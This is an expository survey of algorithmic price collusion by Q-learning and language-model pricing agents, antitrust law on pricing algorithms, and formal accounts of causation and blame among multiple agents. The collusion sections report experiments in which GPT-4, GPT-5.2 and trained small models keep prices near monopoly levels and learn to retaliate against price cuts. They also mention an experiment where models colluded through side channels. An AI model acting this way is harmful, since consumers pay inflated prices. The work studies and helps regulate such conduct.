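The calculation of the best departure does the most damage to the original interpretation. A threat deters cheating only if cheating is unprofitable, but here it is usually profitable if the cheater plans more than one period ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the algorithms stopped experimenting before they learned that cheating was profitable. The test is strict, and a human cartel might fail it too. However, the result held when they trained five pairs of algorithms under Calvano's original stopping rule, although the average gain from cheating fell to 10.4%.

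The reaction to a price increase is weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, a rule that punishes every departure from the agreed price would react the same way. In about nine pairs out of ten, the frozen algorithms return to the same prices from any starting point, so their return after an undercut does not show that they identified it as cheating.

Forcing one algorithm to cut its price does cause its rival to cut too. Calvano and colleagues also inferred that the prospect of this response keeps prices high, but the test doesn't establish that. Consumers pay too much either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy. An authority can break up a cartel enforced by retaliation by making retaliation impossible, whereas algorithms that have merely stopped experimenting would have to resume experimenting or face a new competitor before prices fell. Even then, Calvano and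 colleagues found that algorithms paired with new rivals partly restored high prices when allowed to keep learning.

### Sellers run by language models

Q-learning takes so long to train that few firms would use it to set real prices. A language model needs no such training, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would also keep prices high. They used Calvano's market, with a separate GPT-4 agent for each seller. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent read its instructions, the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, and then set a price.

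Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. In both, they asked the agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. One set included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but the instructions with the profitability reminder led to higher prices and close to monopoly profits.

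Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To find out whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In 3,024 trials, the next price was higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average. Sentences in favor of undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Erasing the agent's other notes each time could have affected prices by itself, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

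These runs date from the winter of 2023–24 and used GPT-4, which is long obsolete. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The effect therefore persisted in a much more capable model, though GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model either.

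Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the price records and found that an agent tended to charge less after its competitor had charged less, which is consistent with retaliation. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in this market even a seller that cares only about its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. When they told a language model to consider only the current period, so that it had no reason to punish anyone, its prices showed the same pattern.

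### Identical prices with different causes

Tran and Yu therefore adapted the forced cut to language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next. They copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that will shape their later answers. They make a seller in one copy cut its price by 10% for one period and leave the other copy unchanged. Any systematic difference in what the rival does next is an effect of the cut. They count the rival's response as enforcement if the cut loses money and the response is stronger than that of a seller interested only in current profit.

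Tran and Yu's clearest result comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model that they trained by rewarding it for profit. They trained some copies against a program that always repeats its rival's last price, and others against a program that keeps undercutting unless a price war stops it. Each trained model then competed with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run of each kind, with gains and losses in units of one period's competitive profit.

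| | Trained against a program that repeats prices | Trained against a program that undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | twice the cost | twice the cost |
| Profit relative to the competitive level | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Rival's response to a 10% cut | none | matches it in full |
| Effect of the cut on the cheater's profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

No analysis of ordinary price records could tell these markets apart, because both sellers charge the same price in nearly every period. In one market, each model has learned to treat undercutting as dangerous, although its copy would not retaliate. In the other, each model would match a price cut, so undercutting by more than a small amount loses money. This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even in those, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

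Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested on pricing without training them, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It matched the full forced price cut, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched 37% of it. But its prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. A regulator who relied on prices would have cleared most of the sessions, although the agents in them may have been as ready to retaliate as those in the sessions with cartel-like prices.

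Reading what the agents write cannot reliably replace the test. Several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated when a rival cheated. The experiment by Fish and colleagues shows that such text can affect the next price, but not that an agent will carry out a threat it has written down.

Tran and Yu check their test on Calvano's Q-learning algorithms, which they treat as a known example of punishment. The algorithms pass, responding to a cheater's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the same kind of algorithm does not deter cheating. The results are compatible because Tran and Yu ask whether one particular cut loses money, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ask whether any departure would make money. An authority that wanted to use forced cuts as evidence would have to decide whether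 enforcement means making one particular cut unprofitable or making every departure unprofitable.

Tran and Yu note that the test also requires a market that someone can copy. To test an agent in commercial use, an investigator would have to build a replica of its market or compare forced price cuts across similar markets, and both methods are less precise. A one-period test could also miss an agent that punishes only large or repeated cuts.

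### What sellers can change

Prices can depend on how a seller connects a language model to the market, as well as on the choice of model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, study a harsher market, where all customers buy from the cheapest seller and standard learning algorithms usually drive prices close to cost. Language models that read the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves. When the models instead read a summary of the history and chose a range of prices with probabilities, which then applied for 25 periods, prices moved toward the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing only the instructions and the model is not enough.

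High prices can arise with hardly any strategy. In the same study, a simple algorithm called UCB, which learns only from its own profits, kept prices near the maximum when it competed with itself. However, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience between sellers make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient seller gains more from undercutting now.

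These experiments are useful for accountability because someone controls many of the causes they identify. A seller chooses its agent's instructions, the information the agent receives and how often it sets a price. An authority could require the seller to test these choices before use and answer for the results, without first deciding whether the agents had colluded. But neither seller could have found the partner effect by testing its own algorithm alone, because the effect on prices depends on which two algorithms learned together.

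### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. US courts do not treat similar prices as proof of an agreement, even when each firm knowingly follows the other. A shop can legally match a competitor's every price cut if it decided to do so by itself. A test that forces a competitor's price down can show that a pricing agent matches the cut, but not that the agent's owner agreed to anything with a competitor.

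When sellers use self-taught pricing agents, there may be no agreement between the sellers to find. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers, is told that it would not, and lets it set prices. If a competitor does the same, customers may pay more even though both merchants acted in good faith. An authority could instead look for an agreement between the agents, but it would then have to explain what it means for a program to agree or intend, a question that tests of intention try to answer. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the behavior they observed depended on the particular pair of algorithms and mostly vanished when either got a new partner, which makes the question harder.

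Agents that can send messages may leave more conventional evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues allowed communication only through prices, but they point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used other channels to collude.

The best-known US case concerns RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data and that it used the data to help them keep rents high. Under a settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old, and accept a monitor. The case did not depend on what an algorithm had learned by itself, because the landlords had contracts with RealPage and supplied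 the data.

Using the same pricing software does not by itself prove a violation. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had restrained trade by licensing the same software.

California has gone further than federal law. Assembly Bill 325, adopted in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", which are methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint under California's antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants.

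Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His statement concerns how firms should supervise their pricing tools, and it does not remove the need to prove an agreement. Two sellers whose separate agents learned to match each other's prices would probably fall outside the California law too. If both agents ran on the same commercial language model and read each other's prices, a court might decide that the model was a common pricing algorithm, but the plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

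## Who caused a crash shared by a driver and a self-driving car

Investigators have to work out what caused a crash from the record of a single event, whereas an authority studying a market can copy it and force a price cut in the copy. In Kerkhove's example, a storm fells a tree across a road and a self-driving car hits the tree. The car was allowed on the road only if its driver paid attention, but the driver was distracted. The car should normally have been able to drive safely by itself. Kerkhove argues that we have to know what caused the collision before we can decide whether to blame the driver, the car or the storm.

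### Three versions of the crash

A simple structural causal model of this case has four variables, each of them true or false: a tree falls, the driver brakes, the car's driving system brakes, and the car crashes. Braking by either the driver or the system is enough to stop the car, so the equation for the crash is:

crash = tree falls, and driver does not brake, and system does not brake

Outside factors, such as the weather and the driver's distraction, determine the other three variables. To apply the but-for test, we change one variable and work out the rest. Without the storm, there would have been no tree and no crash. If either the driver or the system had braked, the car would have stopped. The storm, the driver and the system are therefore each a but-for cause. The test doesn't rank them, so it can't settle whom to blame.

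Now suppose the tree falls so close that the car can miss it only if the system brakes and the driver also steers, and neither happens. Neither failure passes the but-for test, because correcting just one of them would not have prevented the crash. Philosophers call this overdetermination, since each failure was enough for a crash by itself. The storm still passes the test, so an investigator who relied on this test alone would blame only the storm.

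In a third version, the driver swerves to avoid the tree and hits a cyclist. The system was ready to make the same swerve a moment later if the driver did not:

system swerves = tree falls, and driver does not swerve

cyclist is hit = driver swerves, or system swerves

If the driver had not swerved, the system would have, and the car would still have hit the cyclist. The driver's swerve therefore fails the but-for test, even though it caused the collision. This is a case of preemption, in which one event brings about the outcome before a backup can.

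### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The best-known attempt to handle such cases comes from Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, who published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. Under the modified definition, an event or set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

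1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if the events had been different while those variables kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set of events meets the first two conditions.

If no variables need to be held fixed, the second condition is the but-for test, so a single event that passes that test is an actual cause. The third condition removes irrelevant events. For example, the combination of dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing is not a cause of a fire, because dropping the cigarette is enough.

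In the original crash, the storm, the driver's failure and the system's failure are each a cause. When the car needs both steering and braking, changing only one agent's action never prevents the crash, whatever else we hold fixed, but changing both does. The two failures are therefore a cause together, and each is only part of a cause. In the cyclist's case, if we keep the system's actual behavior, which was not to swerve, and remove the driver's swerve, the cyclist is unharmed. The driver's swerve is therefore a cause by itself, and the system is not part of a cause.

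### What to hold fixed

Holding the system's action fixed separates how the cyclist was actually hit from how it might otherwise have happened. The 2001 and 2005 definitions also let the analyst set other variables to values they did not have, with extra conditions to rule out the worst results. All three agree about preemption but disagree about overdetermination. Under the earlier two, the driver's failure to steer is a cause by itself, because the analyst may suppose that the system braked.

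This freedom can make odd things count as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under the earlier definitions, the antidote is a cause of that person's survival, because it would have saved them if the coffee had been poisoned. By the same reasoning, the maker of a safety system could take credit for preventing a danger that never arose. Under the modified definition, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that the modified one is useful.

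Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, repeats the objection that the method requires reasoning about impossible worlds. In the cyclist's case, we have to imagine that neither the driver nor the system swerves, even though the system is working and is programmed to swerve in this situation. The objection seems weaker for machines than for laws of nature, because a system can fail or be switched off.

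A more practical problem is that the answer depends on which variables the analyst chooses. Suppose a model of the cyclist's case includes whether the system was ready to swerve but not whether it did. The driver's swerve and the system's readiness then look like two sufficient causes, so they count as a joint cause under the definition. Adding log data on which of them turned the wheel would change the verdict.

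Halpern shows the same effect with the forest fire, where lightning and a dropped match were each enough to start it. In the basic model, the two are a cause only together. If the analyst adds a variable for "the match started a fire without lightning", the lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match is no longer part of any cause, although the facts and the rule for when the forest burns are the same. Halpern considers this a strength, because the choice of variables expresses what we want to know about the fire. But in an arson trial, the defense would have good reason to prefer the second model, because it doesn't treat the match as part of a cause.

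### Responsibility as the power to prevent

The rival approach bases responsibility on strategies instead of causes. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) holds a group responsible for an outcome if it happened, the group at some point had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did, and no smaller group had one. The group's members must also have known enough to follow the strategy. A driver who hasn't seen a tree can't decide to brake for it, but could have decided to watch the road. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) likewise defines a group as blamable for an outcome if it happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it.

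The table compares the approaches. "Together" means that only the pair qualifies.

| | Braking by either is enough | Steering and braking are both needed | System ready to swerve as a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test on single events | storm, driver, system | storm | storm |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl definition | storm, driver, system | storm; driver and system together | storm, driver |
| Power to prevent | driver, system | driver and system together | driver and system together |

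The storm never appears in the last row because it is not an agent and has no strategies. The other disagreement is about the cyclist. The driver alone could not have protected the cyclist, because the system would have swerved, so only the two together could have prevented the harm. Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a standard example with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. They hold both throwers responsible, although only Suzy's stone broke the bottle.

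Each answer is useful for a different purpose. The causal answer is better for establishing who hit the cyclist, since the system did nothing. But a regulator deciding whether to recall the car needs to know that the car's system would have hit the cyclist too. Yazdanpanah and colleagues give another case in which naming only the direct cause seems too narrow. One enemy poisons a traveller's water, a second empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. A causal analysis identifies only the second enemy, although both together had the power to prevent the death.

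However, requiring a strategy that works whatever others do can also make the responsible group too large. Suppose again that the car needs both steering and braking, but this time the system brakes correctly and only the driver fails. Because the system braked, the driver could have prevented the crash by steering. But steering would not have been enough if the system had also failed, so the driver alone had no guaranteed strategy. The smallest group that had one is the driver and the system together, so the system is part of the responsible group even though it braked correctly.

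Karimian defines both kinds of responsibility for agents that act at the same time and shows that they do not always apply to the same agents. The thesis therefore also defines a combined kind, based on both what an agent caused and what it could have done.

### Turning a causal model into a game

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, explain step by step how to convert a causal model into a game, which connects the two approaches. Their example is a car that avoids a collision. There is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted, but a detector signals the obstacle to a driving assistant, which brakes. The conversion has four steps:

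1. Divide the variables into those that agents control and those that belong to the environment. Here the agents are the driver, the detector and the assistant.
2. Use the causal diagram to decide the order of moves. The driver and the detector move first, at the same time, and the assistant moves next because its action depends on theirs.
3. Treat each possible move as an intervention that replaces the agent's equation with the chosen action.
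4. Use the remaining equations to work out what happens after each combination of moves.

The result is a branching tree, which Kerkhove and colleagues call a causal concurrent game structure. With three agents and two options each, the tree has one starting state, four states after the first moves and eight final states. The original equations also specify what each agent would normally do, so they show which path events actually took.

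Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. Their theorem refers to this game and assumes that all other agents follow their equations. For instance, if the detector had withheld its signal, the assistant would not have braked and the car would have hit the obstacle. The detector therefore had the power to prevent the safe outcome, and its signal is a but-for cause of that outcome.

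Yazdanpanah and colleagues require a strategy that works whatever the other agents do, while this theorem requires only one that works if the others behave as the model predicts. The theorem therefore connects but-for causation to a weaker kind of power than theirs. When only the driver fails, this weaker kind gives the more sensible answer, the driver alone.

The proofs also omit the third condition, that a cause contains nothing superfluous. In Kerkhove's original storm case, the driver and the system together could have prevented the crash, but the pair is not a cause because either one's failure is a cause by itself. The proofs show only that having a preventing strategy is equivalent to meeting the first two conditions with no variables held fixed.

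The result for other Halpern-Pearl causes must also account for the variables held fixed. Kerkhove and colleagues build the game from a model in which those variables can't change, and show that the group that caused the outcome could have prevented it in that game. In the cyclist's case, the driver has a preventing strategy once the system is fixed not to swerve. If the variables held fixed all belong to agents, then those agents and the group that caused the outcome had a joint preventing strategy in the original game. In the cyclist's case, these are the driver and the system, the same pair that the power-to-prevent approach identifies. But an investigator can't use this result to discover causes, because it requires knowing in advance which variables to hold fixed.

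### When chance plays a part

The method doesn't allow chance or mutual dependence between agents, and it requires every variable to have finitely many values. Each game covers only one set of outside circumstances, so an investigator who doesn't know whether the driver was distracted has to build two. The games also grow quickly. With 20 agents that have two options each, a game has more than a million final states.

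*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) deals with chance, though it does not extend this construction. It shows why the power to prevent an outcome is a poor test of responsibility when outcomes are uncertain. In its example, a medical program can choose between three treatments, after which the patient dies with a probability of 55%, 30% or 10%. No treatment guarantees survival, so under the deterministic test the program is never responsible for a death, even if it chooses the most dangerous treatment.

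For a self-driving car, the same test can be too strict. A car might face an accident risk of 0.001% if it keeps its current speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and zero if it stops in a parking lot. Under the test, the car is responsible if it keeps its speed and has an accident, because it could have stopped, but it is not responsible for anything if it speeds up and happens to avoid an accident.

Gladyshev and colleagues propose judging the risk an agent takes, whether or not harm follows. An agent could be responsible for not choosing the safest option, or only for raising the risk above its starting level. The first rule suits the medical program but would require the car to stop. The second lets the car keep its speed, but it would also excuse the program for choosing the worst treatment, because that treatment doesn't raise the patient's risk of death above the 60% it was without treatment.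 Gladyshev and colleagues conclude that different settings need different definitions of responsibility.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also divides responsibility between agents. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

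The first car's decision not to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. The first car's responsibility is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car bears more because it had the better chance of stopping. Together the two cars' responsibilities add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash even if both cars brake. If both cars brake and slide into each other anyway, each has a responsibility of zero.

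Mu and Najib also allow for agents that respond to one another, by computing equilibria in which each agent weighs its own payoff against the responsibility it would bear. However, their measure depends on the agents' policies and not on how a particular crash unfolded, so it shows how much each car's policy added to the danger but not which car's action caused the crash.

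## How blame is shared when a group could have prevented harm

Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, everyone who voted for the winning side is a cause of the result, whether the vote was 11 to 0 or 6 to 5. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) distinguishes these cases by assigning each agent a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before changing the agent's own choice would change the outcome. An agent whose choice was not a cause has a degree of 0.

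Suppose a committee of 11 approves a harmful plan. If the vote was 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch sides before one more switch could defeat the plan, so each member's degree is 1/6. If the vote was 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the plan could have stopped it alone, so each of them has a degree of 1, and the five opponents have a degree of 0.

These numbers add up to 11/6 for the unanimous vote and 6 for the close one, rather than 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

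Degrees of responsibility also depend on which possibilities the analyst allows. When Suzy's stone breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, her degree of responsibility is 1 if we can suppose that Billy throws and misses. If we assume that Billy never misses, we have to suppose that he doesn't throw, which counts as one change and lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2.

### Blame depends on beliefs

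The degree of responsibility assumes the facts are known, while Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what the agent believed before it acted. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

In an example from Chockler and Halpern, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

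A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing of its side effects is responsible for the death but has a degree of blame of 0. A lawyer might reply that the doctor should have known, because the side effects were well documented. The formula can use either the doctor's actual beliefs or the beliefs the doctor should have had, but it doesn't determine which to use.

### Why judging the fishermen one by one lets them all off

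Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner later proposed a measure of blameworthiness that also takes account of what prevention would have cost. For each alternative action, it is

(fall in the probability of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost) / N

where N is a number larger than any of the costs. A small N makes cost a better excuse. The alternative with the highest score determines the agent's blameworthiness. If an agent could have made the outcome 60 percentage points less likely at an extra cost of 20, and N is 100, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

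*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example where this measure fails. A hundred fishermen live by a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, concludes that restraint would be pointless, and overfishes too, so the fish die.

No fisherman alone could have made this outcome noticeably less likely, so each one's blameworthiness is close to 0. We can't call their beliefs unreasonable, because their predictions were correct. Chockler and Halpern's measure is only slightly better. It gives each fisherman a degree of responsibility of 1/91, because 90 others would have to hold back before one fisherman's choice became decisive.

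Friedenberg and Halpern therefore also apply the formula to groups. They ask what the fishermen could have achieved by coordinating, for instance by lobbying for catch limits or installing sensors to monitor catches. Fully modeling how people come to cooperate would be very hard, so Friedenberg and Halpern instead assign a cost to each situation a group could have brought about.

The paper gives no figures for the lake, so the ones here are made up. Suppose the fishermen are sure that the fish will die, and that sensors and fines would cut the probability to 20% at an extra cost of 200. If N is 1,000, the group's blameworthiness is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If no two fishermen speak the same language and coordination would cost 950, the group's blameworthiness drops to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

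The calculation accounts for whether the fishermen could have coordinated and at what cost, but not whether they would have wanted to. Otherwise, self-interested agents could excuse any joint failure by pointing out that none of them had a reason to cooperate.

### Dividing the group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern set three requirements for dividing a group's blame among its members. The members' shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the agents must not change anyone's share. And if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one scenario as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. An agent's Shapley value is the amount of blame it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

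Suppose agents A, B and C draw power from the same line, and it fails. A controls the switches, so B and C could not have prevented the failure without A, but A also needed at least one of them to use less power. Blameworthiness is 0 for each agent alone and for B and C together, 0.6 for A with either B or C, and 0.9 for all three. The table shows what each agent adds in each order of joining the group.

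| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A bears more than half of the total blame because the group could not have prevented the harm without it. B and C each bear some of the blame because A could not have prevented the harm alone.

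If all 100 fishermen are in the same position, each bears a hundredth of the group's blame, or 0.0064 with the figures above, and none can bear more than 0.01. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure therefore leaves each fisherman with almost no blame, which is their own objection to the single-agent measure. Unlike the single-agent measure, theirs also assigns substantial blame to the group as a whole, which a regulator could use to justify a catch limit or a collective fine.

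Joint and several liability does not divide the loss in this way. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that the law has aims besides measuring blame, and that shares still matter when a wrongdoer who paid the whole loss tries to recover money from the others. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to lawsuits in which the damage from one person's act depended on what others had done earlier. The results agreed well with some past court decisions.

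### A committee whose members held different beliefs

Friedenberg and Halpern give exact figures for a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, so the bill fails, although everyone agrees that it should have passed.

The first member voted no and believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could pressure the committee, at a cost of 100 each, and raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Switching her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. The other rows of the table each change one thing about her.

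| Member | Blameworthiness of the group | Member's own share |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Could have switched for 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Thought pressure would add only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Thought pressure would cost 150 each | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| Thought the others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The group's best option in the first row was for all seven to apply pressure while the first member still voted no. This would have cost 700 and raised the bill's chance of passing by 45.3 percentage points. The paper's figures fit an N of 5,000, which gives 0.453 × (5,000 − 700) / 5,000 = 0.390.

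The member who voted yes still bears some blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. The member who thought pressure was less effective bears slightly more blame than the first member, even though the group bears less. A single member's vote matters more when pressure works badly.

Each row uses a different member's beliefs, so the shares in the last column don't divide a common total. Shares have to add up only when they are calculated from the same beliefs. To split actual damages, a court would have to choose one set of beliefs for everyone, such as what a reasonable member would have believed.

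### Blame for a series of decisions

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study agents that act repeatedly, where earlier actions affect later options. They define the loss as the difference between the best average result the agents could have achieved together and the result their actual policies achieve. They compare ways of dividing this loss among the agents.

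One of their requirements is that an agent should never get more blame for switching to a policy that improves the result, if the other agents don't change theirs. Otherwise, the method would punish good performance. The Shapley value fails this requirement, as a small example shows. Two robots deliver goods, and the value of the delivery depends on their routes:

| | Robot 2 takes the new route | Robot 2 takes the old route |
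|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes the new route | 10 | 5 |
| Robot 1 takes the old route | 4 | 5 |

Suppose robot 1 keeps taking the old route. If robot 2 takes the new one, the result is 4, a loss of 6 from the possible 10. Robot 2 could have gained 1 by switching alone, but would have added nothing if robot 1 had already switched, so its Shapley share of the blame is the average, 0.5. If robot 2 takes the old route too, the result improves to 5, but robot 2's share rises to 2.5 because robot 1 can no longer reach 10 unless robot 2 also switches.

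A simpler method, marginal contribution, blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing only its own policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a method called average participation. For every possible group, it divides the group's possible gain equally among the members that make a difference, then averages over the groups. The table gives robot 1's blame first, then robot 2's.

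| | Robot 2 takes the new route (loss 6) | Robot 2 takes the old route (loss 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Marginal contribution | 6 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Average participation | 3 and 1.33 | 0.83 and 0.83 |

Marginal contribution rewards robot 2 for adapting, but it assigns blame of 7 for a loss of 6 in one case and no blame for a loss of 5 in the other. Average participation also rewards robot 2 and never assigns more blame than the loss, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

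Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of sharing blame can at once divide the entire loss, treat equal agents equally, spare agents that make no difference, and avoid punishing an improvement.

They tested the methods in two simulated environments. In the first, two agents steer the same vehicle across a grid where some squares carry a penalty, and the second agent can override the first agent by taking a penalty. They trained the second agent with models of the first agent that varied in accuracy. The second agent performs best with an accurate model, so it should get the least blame in that case. It did under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value.

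In the second environment, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. They earn a reward only if at least m of them take the lower path, but all four always take the upper one. When one agent is enough, marginal contribution assigns the full loss to each of the four. When two or more are necessary, it assigns no loss to anyone, because no agent could have prevented the loss alone. The Shapley value always distributes the entire loss. The new method, average participation, distributes all of it when m is 1. Its formula gives 73% when m is 2, 33% when m is 3 and 7% when m is 4, so the share it explains shrinks as more agents need to coordinate.

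An investigator often has to estimate the agents' policies from records of their actions. Using the best estimate tended to assign agents too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent no more than the lowest blame it would receive under any plausible set of policies. They name this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The principle protects agents from excessive blame, but the total blame assigned falls as the uncertainty grows. With marginal contribution, the total fell to zero even when the uncertainty was fairly small.

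All the agents in this study receive the same reward. With self-interested agents, someone would first have to decide whose loss to measure, and that choice could change every agent's share of the blame.

### Blame for a single outcome

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) analyze single recorded runs, because an average loss doesn't show who is responsible for a particular failure. They find that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by having a worse policy.

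An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes the first. If the assassin would not have tried again, changing that one action would have saved the victim, and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a degree of responsibility of 1. If the assassin would have used the second chance after passing up the first, two actions would have to change, and the measure gives 1/2, so the more determined assassin gets the lower score. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by no longer counting an agent's own backup actions in its favor, which gives both assassins a 1.

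They also changed what counts as a cause, excluding an action if the agent would have faced a different situation in the imagined version of events, since the agent might then have acted differently. To measure the effect, they simulated the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions per game. Most games had at least 13 actual causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, because a cause can combine several actions. Correcting for the problems they had identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how they calculated responsibility. An investigator's choice of causal definition can therefore substantially change how much blame each agent receives.

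### What each agent knew when it acted

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) starts from a game tree instead of a causal model. The tree contains every possible sequence of moves and what each player knows at each point. A group gets the value 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise, and the Shapley value turns these values into individual shares of responsibility.

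A group can have three kinds of responsibility for an outcome. It has forward responsibility if it could have guaranteed from the start that the outcome would not happen. It has strategic responsibility if, given what it knew, it had this power at some point as events actually unfolded. Causal responsibility applies the but-for test to the group while holding everyone else's strategies fixed. Each kind also requires that no smaller group meet the same condition.

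In one example, three people need first aid after a car accident. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can save one victim. Each bystander has 1/4 of the forward responsibility, since any three of them could save everyone. Suppose the first and third help, the other two don't, and one victim dies. The fourth bystander bears all the strategic responsibility, because only the fourth could be certain that helping would decide whether everyone survived.

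A bystander's share of causal responsibility also depends on their influence over others. Suppose only the first bystander helps, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third then bears 2/3 of the causal responsibility because they didn't set an example, and the second and fourth bear 1/6 each. If nobody's help had depended on anyone else's, these three would have borne 1/3 each.

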